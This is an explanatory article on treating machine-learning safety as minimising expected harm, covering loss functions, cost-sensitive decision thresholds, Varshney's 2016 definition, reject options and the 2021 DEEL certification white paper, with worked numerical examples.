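# Defining machine-learning safety as low expected harm, and training models to minimise it

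## Loss, risk and harm in machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Engineers collect cases for which they already know the right answer, and a computer adjusts a program, called a model, until it gets most of those cases right. People then use the model on new cases, for example to find pedestrians in a camera image or to tell a harmless mole from a cancerous one. The model will make some mistakes, and some of those will injure people. So one natural measure of a model's safety is how much harm to expect from its predictions. Varshney (2016) built a definition of safety on this idea in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*.

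Stating the idea precisely requires a little statistics and some care with the word "risk", which statisticians and safety engineers use differently.

### Inputs, labels and losses

A model h receives an input x and returns a prediction h(x). The correct answer for that input is the label, y. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), uses the example of abalone, a kind of sea snail. The input is the number of rings on the shell, and the label is the snail's sex. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes is to guess male for eight rings or fewer and female for nine or more. It is still often wrong, because most ring counts have nearly as many males as females.

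A loss function, written ℓ(h(x), y), takes a model's prediction h(x) and the label y and returns a number for how bad the prediction is. Designers use these numbers to compare models. The simplest loss function is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. When predictions are numbers, a common choice is the squared error, (h(x) − y)². If the true value is 10, a prediction of 12 has a loss of 4 and a prediction of 15 has a loss of 25. The designer chooses the loss function, and it need not be related to harm.

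A single prediction says little about a model, so the next step is an average. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is each possible value times its probability, all added up. (For one roll of a fair die it is 3.5.) The statistical risk of a model is the expected value of its loss:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

Here E means "expected value of", and the capital letters stand for an input and its label, drawn at random from all the cases the model could face. With the zero-one loss, the statistical risk is the probability that the model gets a case wrong.

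Nobody can calculate this number for a real task. The sum needs the probability of every possible pair of input and label. For a car's camera, that means the probability of every street scene in every kind of light and weather, with and without a pedestrian in it. And as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out about the snails, a person who could list the whole population with its labels would have no use for a model, because looking up the answer would do. What engineers have instead is a sample of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The average loss over the sample is the empirical risk, and anyone with the data can compute it:

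R̂(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, in the hope that its statistical risk will be low too. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) set out the conditions under which this hope is reasonable. The examples must be drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the cases the model will be used on, and there must be enough of them for the size of the family of models being considered. With a large family and few examples, some model will score well by luck and the procedure will pick it, so even zero training errors guarantee little about statistical risk.

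This is why engineers keep some examples back for testing. In Vapnik's illustration, researchers trained a network on 9,709 handwritten and printed digits from US mail and tested it on 2,007 others, of which it misread 5.1%. The best later method misread 3.3%, and people misread about 2.5%.

During training, the computer repeatedly makes a slight change to the model's internal numbers and checks whether the training loss has fallen. The zero-one loss is unsuitable for this because a slight change usually alters no predictions, so the error count stays the same. Designers of classifiers therefore tend to use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that outside learning theory people often say "loss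 function" when they mean the empirical risk.

### Two meanings of risk

So far, "risk" has meant the average of whatever loss the designer chose. In the lecture note *Risk vs Risk*, Kakade would prefer that machine learning drop the word, because in classical statistics risk also averages over the training sets a method might have received, so it measures the method rather than one trained model. From here on, "statistical risk" always means the expected loss of one given model.

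Safety engineers define risk differently. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). A model's statistical risk can be tiny while its safety risk is intolerable, or the reverse. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) includes a footnote warning readers that the two kinds of risk are unrelated.

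That is true of the usual losses, but a designer can choose a loss function that makes statistical risk a safety risk too. One long-standing way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety introduced this meaning of "risk" into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. If severity means the number of people killed, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths. Statistical risk is also an expected value, so it measures safety risk when the loss function measures severity.

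The standards only require a "combination" of probability and severity, so multiplying them is a choice. Multiplying implies that a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people is exactly as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person, and many people would disagree.

### What an ordinary loss leaves out

A detector produces a false negative when it misses something that is there, and a false positive when it reports something that is not. These errors rarely matter equally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aircraft engine may have a defect, and delaying the flight for an engine that turns out to be sound is much better than flying with a faulty one. The zero-one loss does not reflect this difference, because it assigns a loss of 1 to either error.

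Cross-entropy has the same problem because its formula uses only the probability of the correct label. Suppose a lesion is a melanoma and the model gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.2. The loss is about 1.61 whether the other 0.8 went to a different cancer or to a harmless mole. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) make this criticism of medical image models in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*. They argue that confusing two benign lesions is a manageable disagreement, whereas calling a melanoma benign may kill the patient.

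A common remedy is to give more weight to classes with few examples. On one set of skin images, this cut the share of malignant lesions that the model classified as benign from 39.09% to 25.73%. But it works only to the extent that the rare condition is the dangerous one, and a rare harmless condition would get the same extra weight.

Training a language model with cross-entropy also gives every word equal weight, including the one word in an instruction that matters for safety. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, giving extra weight to safety-critical values raised the share of headings a model recovered correctly from 20.8% to 67.7%.

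Counting all errors equally is sometimes fine. Misreading a digit of the postal code on an envelope delays the letter. A wrong first digit sends it further astray than a wrong last digit, but few people would bother to include that difference in the loss.

The harm a mistake does often depends on the situation as well as on the kind of mistake. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to a robot's straying from its path, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision. It then scales these costs by speed, closeness to obstacles and the quality of the sensor readings, which can raise the cost of a near miss from 5 to 20. An ordinary loss ℓ(h(x), y) can't account for these factors because it doesn't take the input x. A harm function does: L(x, h(x), y) is the harm done when the input is x, the prediction is h(x)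 and the truth is y. Its average over the cases that arise in use, E[L(X, h(X), Y)], is the expected harm. This formula has the same form as the one for statistical risk, but it measures harm instead of error.

### Two detectors with the same error rate

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each process 1,000 camera frames and make 10 errors. Detector A misses 4 pedestrians and raises 6 false alarms, while Detector B misses 1 and raises 9. Each miss has a loss of 100, because the car may hit someone, and each false alarm has a loss of 1, because the car brakes unnecessarily. Correct predictions have a loss of 0.

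| | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Expected harm per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 4 | 6 | 1% | (4 × 100 + 6 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.406 |
| Detector B | 1 | 9 | 1% | (1 × 100 + 9 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.109 |

By error rate the two are equal. By expected harm, A is nearly four times as bad.

The choice between these two detectors hardly depends on the figure of 100, because B has the lower expected harm whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. The figure matters more if B is compared with a hypothetical Detector C that misses nobody and raises 200 false alarms. C's expected harm is 0.200, which is worse than B's. If a miss is weighted at 1,000 instead of 100, B's expected harm rises to 1.009 and C becomes much the better choice. The two are equal when a miss is 191 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a designer cannot determine from any amount of camera data whether the ratio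 should be higher or lower than that.

The same costs can also change how a car uses an existing model. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) starts from a cost matrix, a table with the cost of each possible prediction for each possible truth, and picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost. If the model gives a probability p that a pedestrian is ahead, driving on has an expected cost of 100 × p and braking has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Braking has the lower expected cost once p passes 1/101, or about 1%. Standard training methods are designed to maximise accuracy, which in effect puts the threshold at 50%. For several common methods, Elkan recommends training the model in the ordinary way and applying the costs when making each decision. This relies on calibration, meaning that events the model gives a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time.

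A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but also produces more false alarms, so a fall in misses does not show that a model has got better at telling people from shadows. Ferzana's robot experiment illustrates this. In simulation, weighting the training examples by cost raised the share of near misses that a simple model predicted from 85.1% to 98.5%. The share of harmless moments that it flagged as dangerous also rose, from 14.3% to 33.3%, and to 49.9% in the most cautious version. When Ferzana compared methods at the same false-positive rate, the advantage shrank to 98.6% against 98.4%, so most of the gain had come from flagging more moments as dangerous. The headline figure, a fall in the cost of missed failures from 1,940 to 82, leaves out false alarms, which expected harm would include.

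The detector example assumed several things that the designers of a real system would have to supply. Its harm values of 100 and 1, for instance, were made up. Ferzana describes the robot's values of 1, 5 and 25 as reasonable engineering judgement, and other designers might use crash records, doctors' opinions or the law. The source of the harm function is therefore worth checking in every case.

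There was also no account of which roads the 1,000 frames showed, or whether any of them showed a child running out from behind a parked van. The sample was small, too. If A and B were equally good at spotting pedestrians and their misses were independent, five misses would still split at least as unevenly as four to one about three times in eight. It is unclear how the engineers estimated the distribution of situations that the system meets in use, including the rare ones that do most of the damage.

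Engineers can include harm in the training loss, where it shapes what the model learns, or in the decision rule, as with the 1% threshold for braking. If they only measure harm once the model is finished, they can use the result to choose which detector to buy, but the measurement doesn't improve either one.

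## Varshney's 2016 definition of safe machine learning

The definition of safety that Varshney proposed in 2016 covers both expected harm and missing knowledge. It includes missing knowledge because engineers often don't know how likely a harmful event is, or haven't thought of it at all.

The definition starts from the outcomes a system produces. People may or may not want an outcome, and society can put a cost on it, though sometimes with difficulty. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost is above some threshold. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, Varshney gives the example of a recommendation for the wrong film, which is a mistake but probably not a safety concern.

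Varshney uses "risk" to mean expected harm. Calculating it requires the probabilities of the outcomes. Engineers who don't fully know these probabilities face epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, even if nobody can get that knowledge in practice. Aleatoric uncertainty, as in the roll of a fair die, remains however much one knows. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. *Safety*, a later chapter by Varshney in a Manning textbook, describes this as minimising two types of uncertainty.

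Varshney describes the threshold only in words, but it is easy to add to the harm function. If c is the cost of an outcome and τ is the threshold, then L(x, h(x), y) equals c when c exceeds τ, and 0 otherwise. Varshney gives no value for τ and requires only that the cost be high enough "in some human sense".

### Where the definition came from

Varshney took the definition from safety engineering. Slides from IBM Research (2022) still use it and credit it to the philosopher Niklas Möller. In *Analysing Safety* (2005), Möller objected to the traditional view that safety is just the inverse of risk. Every risk figure is an estimate, and this view leaves out how much the people making the estimate don't know.

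Möller's colleague Sven Ove Hansson made the same objection by looking at what engineers do. His *Safe Design* (2006) contrasts a roulette table, where a gambler knows the probabilities, with a choice between two dinner parties, where a guest doesn't. Engineering decisions are usually more like the choice between dinner parties. Engineers may know how often a valve fails, but not how people will behave around a new machine. For example, drivers given better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

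Engineers allow for this with safety factors. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can hold twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The extra strength protects against risks that probability can describe, such as unusually heavy loads or weak steel, although engineers seldom have enough data to say how common the extremes are. It also protects against mistakes in the theory, unforeseen kinds of failure, and human error. Hansson argues that engineers can't give meaningful probabilities to these.

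Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and the same money would save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation might be wrong.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 safety practices from engineering into four categories, and Varshney looked for a counterpart to each category in machine learning. For inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it, Varshney suggests using models that people can understand and inputs that cause the outcome. Such models may be less accurate on test data that resembles the training data, but people can spot and remove quirks that would cause problems on other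 data. Procedural safeguards include audits and open data. Varshney's proposals for the other two categories, safety reserves and safe failure, are more mathematical and depend on how a model should make decisions.

### The same error in different situations

The harm function takes the input x because the same error can matter more in one situation than in another, as with the robot whose errors did more harm the faster it moved. In an example from Varshney's talk, a spam filter makes the same error when it hides an urgent email sent by the user's boss as when it hides an unimportant email, and only the input, the email itself, shows which mistake is worse.

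Elkan gives a similar example with credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. If the probability is 5%, the bank should approve the $100 payment and refuse the $10,000 one.

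Applications also differ in how much harm a wrong label can do. A wrong label can change someone's life if the model is diagnosing disease, approving loans or informing a prison sentence. Varshney calls these Type A applications. In Type B applications, such as choosing how much to compress a video or which news story to put at the top of a page, a wrong label makes the service slightly worse.

### The decision with the least expected harm

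The 1% threshold for braking in the earlier example is one case of a general rule. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is present, given the input x. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct answers cost nothing. Reporting a pedestrian then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c_FP, and staying silent has one of p × c_FN, so reporting is better when

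p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives p × (c_FP + c_FN) > c_FP, so the detector should report a pedestrian when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5, and with costs of 1 and 100 it is again 1/101, or about 0.0099. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and if that ratio depends on x, the threshold does too. Following this rule for every input also minimises overall expected harm, because that is an average over inputs.

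However, the rule needs a value for p. Suppose the training data included very few foggy nights, and the engineers know only that p on a foggy night is between 0.005 and 0.02. With harms of 1 and 100, the expected harm at each end of that range is as follows.

| | If p = 0.005 | If p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Report a pedestrian | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Stay silent | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The threshold of 0.0099 lies inside the range, so silence is better at one end and reporting is better at the other. The rule therefore no longer determines which to choose.

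### Why a low average loss is not enough

Varshney accepts that empirical risk minimisation has been very successful and that it addresses the risk part of safety. It does much less to address uncertainty, partly because the training examples may not come from the operating distribution. Engineers can sometimes correct for a known difference. Elkan gives a formula for the case where only the share of positive examples changes. If half the training frames contained a pedestrian, but only 1% of frames on the road do, a model's probability of 0.5 should become 0.01. But to rely on this correction, engineers have to know the 1% figure and that nothing else has changed.

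Even when the training examples come from the right distribution, they may leave large gaps. A model still produces a prediction for an input unlike any in its training data, and that prediction depends on the assumptions built into the type of model, such as that a trend continues in a straight line.

Varshney's next reason is that a model may make only a few predictions once it is in use. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a serious misdiagnosis for each patient, and a clinic uses it on 20 patients. There is about an 18% chance of at least one serious misdiagnosis, which would make the clinic's error rate 5% or more. A web portal with a billion clicks will get very close to its expected error rate. This is a good reason to look at more than the average, but it is odd to count it as epistemic uncertainty, because the clinic could know the 1% exactly and still be unlucky. The clinic needs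 a measure of how bad the unlucky cases are, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average harm over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

Varshney's last reason is the familiar one that an ordinary loss measures error and not harm.

Varshney argues that these problems mostly affect Type A applications. Companies with Type B applications often have billions of examples and can run large experiments on their users, so they face little uncertainty and can focus on average performance.

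### Planning for the worst case

For situations like the foggy night, Varshney borrows from safety factors and safety margins. Let θ stand for whatever the engineers don't know. R(h, θ) is the expected harm of model h if the truth is θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest expected harm that someone who knew θ could have achieved. Varshney suggests choosing the model that minimises one of these:

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

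max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. Both compare the model with the best possible one. Without that comparison, the worst case might be one in which every model does badly, and the designer would learn little about which one to choose.

In the foggy example, θ is p. Reporting a pedestrian compares worst with silence when p is 0.005. Its expected harm is then 0.995, against 0.5 for silence, which gives a ratio of 1.99 and a difference of 0.495. Silence compares worst with reporting when p is 0.02, with a ratio of 2.04 and a difference of 1.02. Reporting is the better choice under both formulas, but only narrowly under the ratio. If the top of the range were 0.019, the ratio for silence would fall to 1.94, and silence would be the better choice under the ratio but not under the difference. Varshney doesn't say which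 formula to prefer. The difference seems easier to defend when the numbers measure harm, because doubling a tiny harm is not as bad as doubling a large one.

The range matters at least as much as the formula. If the engineers assumed nothing about p and let it range from 0 to 1, the largest difference would be 1 for reporting and 100 for staying silent, so the detector would report a pedestrian in every such frame. To get a useful answer, someone has to use knowledge or judgement to rule out some values of θ.

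### Declining to answer

Some machines fail safely. A fuse cuts the current, and a train stops if the driver lets go of the handle. Varshney's equivalent for a model is the reject option, in which the model gives no answer and a person usually takes over. In the standard version, giving no answer has a fixed loss, and the model uses this option when the expected loss of its best answer is higher.

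A classifier that can decline to make a prediction typically does so when an input is close to its decision boundary, where two labels are about equally likely. Varshney warns that this works only where there is plenty of data. Where data is sparse, the boundary's position is a guess, so being far from it is no reason for confidence. Varshney therefore recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls refusal near the boundary "ambiguity rejection" and refusal for lack of similar data "novelty rejection".

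*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives an example of the danger. Nearly all the inputs are between −3 and 3, and the label follows a straight line plus some noise, which is smallest at an input of −8. Suppose a model declines to predict whenever the noise alone gives an expected squared error above 1. It will predict only for inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains fewer than one input in a thousand. If the model learned its line from ten examples, almost certainly none of them were in that range.

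Franc and Paplham propose that a model should decline to predict when its expected regret is too high. Regret is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knew the true distribution. Varshney's second formula uses the same kind of difference, but expected regret applies to a single input and averages over the plausible values of θ instead of taking the maximum. In the example, expected regret is low near the ten examples and rises with distance from them.

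Low regret doesn't make an answer safe, though. If a disease is unpredictable, even the best possible predictor will often be wrong about it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore consider a model that must keep both its average loss and its average regret below set limits, while answering as many inputs as possible. They prove that the best rule is to decline when

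(1 − λ) × A + λ × E

is above some cut-off. A is the loss that even a fully informed predictor would expect on that input, E is the regret, and λ is a number between 0.5 and 1 that depends on the limits. So regret never gets less weight than unavoidable loss. If the loss measures harm, this comes close to a formal version of Varshney's definition, with one limit for risk and another for ignorance.

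A and E have to be estimated, and there is no agreed way to test the estimates. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets in which many people had labelled each image. Some methods that ranked top on one common test of epistemic uncertainty ranked bottom on another. One popular test measures how well a method detects inputs from a different source, but the ideal score for that test does not depend on the loss. Designers therefore cannot act on the instruction to reduce epistemic uncertainty until they specify which decision the estimate is for.

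Abstaining can also be dangerous. A doctor can look at a scan that a model has declined to classify, but a car at motorway speed may not have time to hand control to its driver. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) points out that the cut-off for abstaining needs separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk, and that a system that takes actions needs a cautious default.

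### Whose harm counts

All of these methods start from a harm function, and people may disagree about what it should include. Varshney's example is a model that decides on loan applications. The applicant wants the loan whether or not they are likely to repay it. The lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay. Society wants the system to be fair to groups that the law protects, such as those defined by race or gender.

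These wishes lead to different models. Suppose the lender loses 5 when a borrower defaults and gains 1 when a borrower repays. The lender should then refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6. If the harm function counts only the applicant's disappointment at being refused, the best model approves everyone. That may be too simple a view of the applicant's interests, since defaulting on a loan can ruin someone. An ordinary loss function reflects the lender's interests, so a designer who uses one without considering whose harm to count in effect favours the lender.

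Varshney proposes representing society's view with a limit on the ratio of the harm to a protected group to the harm to everyone else. The formula in the 2016 paper has two problems. First, it sets a minimum for the ratio, such as 4/5. A minimum makes sense for something good, like the share of applicants who get a job, but for harm it would prevent the protected group from being harmed much less than others while allowing it to be harmed any amount more. The limit should be a maximum, such as 5/4. Second, the formula uses each group's total harm without dividing by the group's size. If 10% of applicants were in the protected group and everyone faced the same expected harm, the ratio would be 0.11. In the talk, Varshney refers to a ratio of conditional risks, meaning the expected harm per member of each group, which corrects for group size.

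A lender could meet even the corrected limit by treating the other applicants worse, which helps nobody. The limit therefore has to be combined with the aim of lowering expected harm.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh, extends the 2016 argument to cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Varshney's talk covers the same three kinds of application as the paper and explains why the harm function is a particular problem for these machines. People have to judge how harmful each outcome is. Varshney describes this as eliciting society's values, and expects the answers to depend on the context.

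Costs are hard to set correctly even in a table with four entries. Elkan found a mistake in the cost matrix published with a well-known set of German credit data. It gives a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two results. With four customers, one for each entry, the bank ends up 4 worse off. With four customers who all borrow and repay, it ends up 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the total costs from the table differ by only 6. The table includes the missed profit on a refused customer as a cost but leaves out the profit from a good loan.

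Nobody could write the whole table for a car. A street scene described by twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states, even before counting the car's possible actions in each. Designers can ask people about only a small share of these and must generalise to the rest, which is another prediction that can be wrong. Varshney considers this the central problem for such systems. It is usually called value alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people value.

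### Problems with the harm threshold

The threshold for harm seems a sensible way to keep trivial mistakes out of the definition, but it causes trouble if a designer puts it into the harm function. Suppose an unnecessary stop has a cost of 1, a missed pedestrian has a cost of 100, and the threshold is 5. An unnecessary stop then doesn't count as a harm, so c_FP becomes 0, and the detector should report a pedestrian whenever the probability of one is above 0. The car brakes at every frame, and its expected harm is zero.

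A car that never moves is safe in this sense, because it won't hit anyone, but nobody would buy it. A designer who trains a model on harms above the threshold therefore also needs to account for smaller harms, perhaps by limiting false alarms. The threshold also has to apply to the situation rather than the type of error. For example, braking for a shadow is a nuisance on an empty road but may cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.

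The definition can also miss small costs that add up. If a news site slightly misleads a hundred million readers, and the cost to each is below the threshold, the total harm by this definition is zero. Varshney does mention that sets of events have costs, as single events do, so a defender could apply the threshold to the total. In that case, choosing news stories may not belong among the harmless Type B applications. The threshold seems more useful for deciding which projects need safety work than for comparing two models within a project.

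In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the designer names a harmful event, and the system limits the probability that it happens. This is simpler than scoring how harmful each outcome is, but it treats every version of the event as equally bad.

### The Bayesian reply

Many statisticians would reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so they can assign a probability to anything, including the possible values of p. Varshney acknowledges this view in the paper and the talk but keeps the distinction without arguing for it.

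A Bayesian can reply that the engineers should average over their uncertainty about p. Suppose they believe there is a 70% chance that p is 0.005 on the foggy night and a 30% chance that it is 0.02. The average is 0.0095, which settles the decision. Because it is just below the threshold of 0.0099, the detector should stay silent, with an expected harm of 0.95.

A Bayesian also doesn't need a separate instruction to reduce uncertainty. If the engineers could find out the true value of p first, the detector would stay silent in one case and report a pedestrian in the other. Expected harm would fall to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.644. This reduction of 0.306 equals the expected regret in Franc and Paplham's rule. If the engineers already knew that p was 0.0095, they would have no uncertainty about p left to reduce, so they could not lower expected harm this way. On this view, reducing epistemic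 uncertainty is worthwhile when it lowers expected harm, and expected harm is the only measure needed.

The same reasoning can justify Hansson's lifeboats. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than calculated, so the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $1 million.

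But someone has to estimate the "one chance in a thousand", and Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. In the foggy example, changing the engineers' 30% to 35% would raise the average to 0.01025 and reverse the decision. Few engineers could defend one figure over the other.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, are sympathetic to the Bayesian approach. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from acting on its beliefs. But they stress that the best decision given those beliefs can still turn out badly, because the beliefs may not match reality. They therefore treat testing a model against the world as separate from measuring its uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead includes the mismatch in the risk, as a bias term, but estimating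 that term also requires evidence from outside the model.

Varshney's second condition is therefore useful mainly as a warning against trusting unchecked probabilities, and less useful for choosing between models. Suppose engineers estimate one model's expected harm at 0.10, with a range of 0.02 to 0.50. After much more testing, they estimate another's at 0.12, with a range of 0.11 to 0.13. The first has less risk and the second has less uncertainty, but the definition includes no rule for weighing one against the other. A Bayesian who trusts the estimates would choose the first model, while a designer who plans for the worst case would choose the second.

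## The 2021 white paper on certifying machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars

In March 2021 the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable machine learning, adopted Varshney's definition and tried to fit it to the rules its members already worked under in the aircraft, railway and car industries. The members were engineers and researchers from Airbus, Safran, Thales, the railway company SNCF, the car maker Renault, the car-parts supplier Continental and several other organisations. In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues use "certification" broadly to mean showing that a system meets its safety requirements, whether or not an outside authority checks.

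Aviation rules require that no single failure can disable a large airliner's flight controls, and that the controls fail no more than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the failure rates of the parts. Ordinary software has no parts to wear out, so the standards treat software faults as developers' mistakes and require stricter development methods where a fault could do more damage.

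A trained model fits neither treatment. It is software, but it will misread some images even if its developers follow every rule. Delseny and colleagues therefore argue that a model's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as the specification for a hardware part does. They warn that their chapter on probability is unfinished and may contain inaccuracies.

### Putting harm into the loss

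The workgroup's example is a car that detects pedestrians with its front camera. The workgroup rates missing a pedestrian as catastrophic, because the person could be injured, and a false detection as "solely major", because the car may brake hard unnecessarily. Both terms come from aviation engineers' severity scale, on which "major" is two steps below "catastrophic". The usual loss functions give both errors the same weight.

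Delseny and colleagues follow Varshney in measuring a model's safety by its expected harm, E[L(X, h(X), Y)]. They define a safe model as one that minimises this quantity, and say a designer can get one by putting the harm into the loss function.

The proposal takes up one paragraph, with no harm values and no experiment. For hints on designing such a loss, the workgroup points to some common scores, which it describes as asymmetric. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians who are really there, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model reports. These do separate the two errors, but a third score on the list, F1, does not. Its formula simplifies to

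F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pedestrians correctly reported, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. A miss and a false alarm have the same weight in the denominator. Take the earlier pair of detectors, one with 4 misses and 6 false alarms and the other with 1 miss and 9 false alarms, and suppose there were 200 pedestrians to find. Both have an F1 of about 0.975, although the first had nearly four times the expected harm.

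### What the workgroup changed

The second part of Varshney's definition, reducing epistemic uncertainty, is missing from the workgroup's version. Delseny and colleagues do discuss missing knowledge elsewhere in the chapter. They ask how engineers could ever list all the events that might happen, and they mention "black swans", events that nobody had imagined beforehand.

The workgroup would like a definition that can express safety factors and safety margins, and suggests that including severity might achieve this. But Varshney's formulas for both compare a model across all the plausible values of something the engineers don't know, so they don't work with a definition that leaves out missing knowledge.

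The other change is subtler. For Varshney the outcome is uncertain and each outcome has a cost. Delseny and colleagues write that the cost itself is uncertain, though its distribution may be available. Suppose that after 95% of misses nothing happens, because the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps back. Another 4% cause an injury, with a harm of 500, and 1% cause a death, with a harm of 8,000. Varshney would count three outcomes with three costs. In the workgroup's wording there is one event, a miss, with a cost that varies. The average is the same either way:

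0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 500 + 0.01 × 8,000 = 100

So the formula for expected harm still holds, as long as L is understood as an average over what happens after the prediction. The average doesn't show how the harm is spread, so a designer who sees only the figure of 100 can't tell whether every miss causes a moderate injury or one in a hundred kills someone, which matters to anyone who wants to limit deaths in particular.

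### The least harmful model may still be too harmful

The workgroup defines a safe model as the one with the least expected harm, but that model may still be too harmful to use. Suppose a company trains three detectors for driving at night, with expected harms of 9, 7 and 6 per hour, and will accept at most 0.01. The third detector is safe by the workgroup's definition, even though it far exceeds the company's limit. If an engineer then trains a fourth with an expected harm of 5, the third is no longer safe by that definition, even though it hasn't changed.

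More training may not help either. Delseny and colleagues define the Bayes risk as the lowest statistical risk any predictor could achieve on a task. When the loss measures harm, this is the lowest expected harm possible with the given inputs. If a person in dark clothes on an unlit road leaves no trace in the camera image, no model can find that person. The company would have to add an infrared camera, slow the car down, or keep it off such roads at night.

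Safety standards compare risk with a limit instead. The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By that definition, several detectors could be safe at once, or none could be. Minimising expected harm is a sensible way to try to bring risk below a limit, but someone still has to choose the limit.

### Definitions that keep severity and probability apart

The white paper quotes the definition of risk in ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems that has since been revised. ARP4754A defines risk as the combination of how often an occurrence happens and how severe it is. The ISO/IEC guide and Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act refer instead to the probability and severity of harm.

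These can refer to different events, though they sound alike. In aviation practice, as Delseny and colleagues describe it, engineers assign the severity to the failure that leads to the harm. They would class a missed pedestrian as catastrophic even if the pedestrian stepped back in time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian once in 100 million hours, and one miss in a hundred is fatal. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the misses are ten times too frequent, even though the rate of deaths, 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is a tenth of the limit.

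Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, while aviation engineers set a separate maximum rate for each level of severity. The workgroup notes this difference and suggests that a formal definition linked to severity would be a good starting point, but doesn't write one.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the limits are 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures and 10⁻⁵ per hour for major ones. Suppose also that a designer assigns a harm of 100 to a catastrophic failure and 1 to a major one.

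| | Catastrophic failures per hour | Major failures per hour | Expected harm per hour | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| System 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.01 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

System 1 has less than a quarter of the expected harm of System 2, but a hundred times as many catastrophes, ten times more than the limit allows. Its average harm is still lower because its rate of major failures is low.

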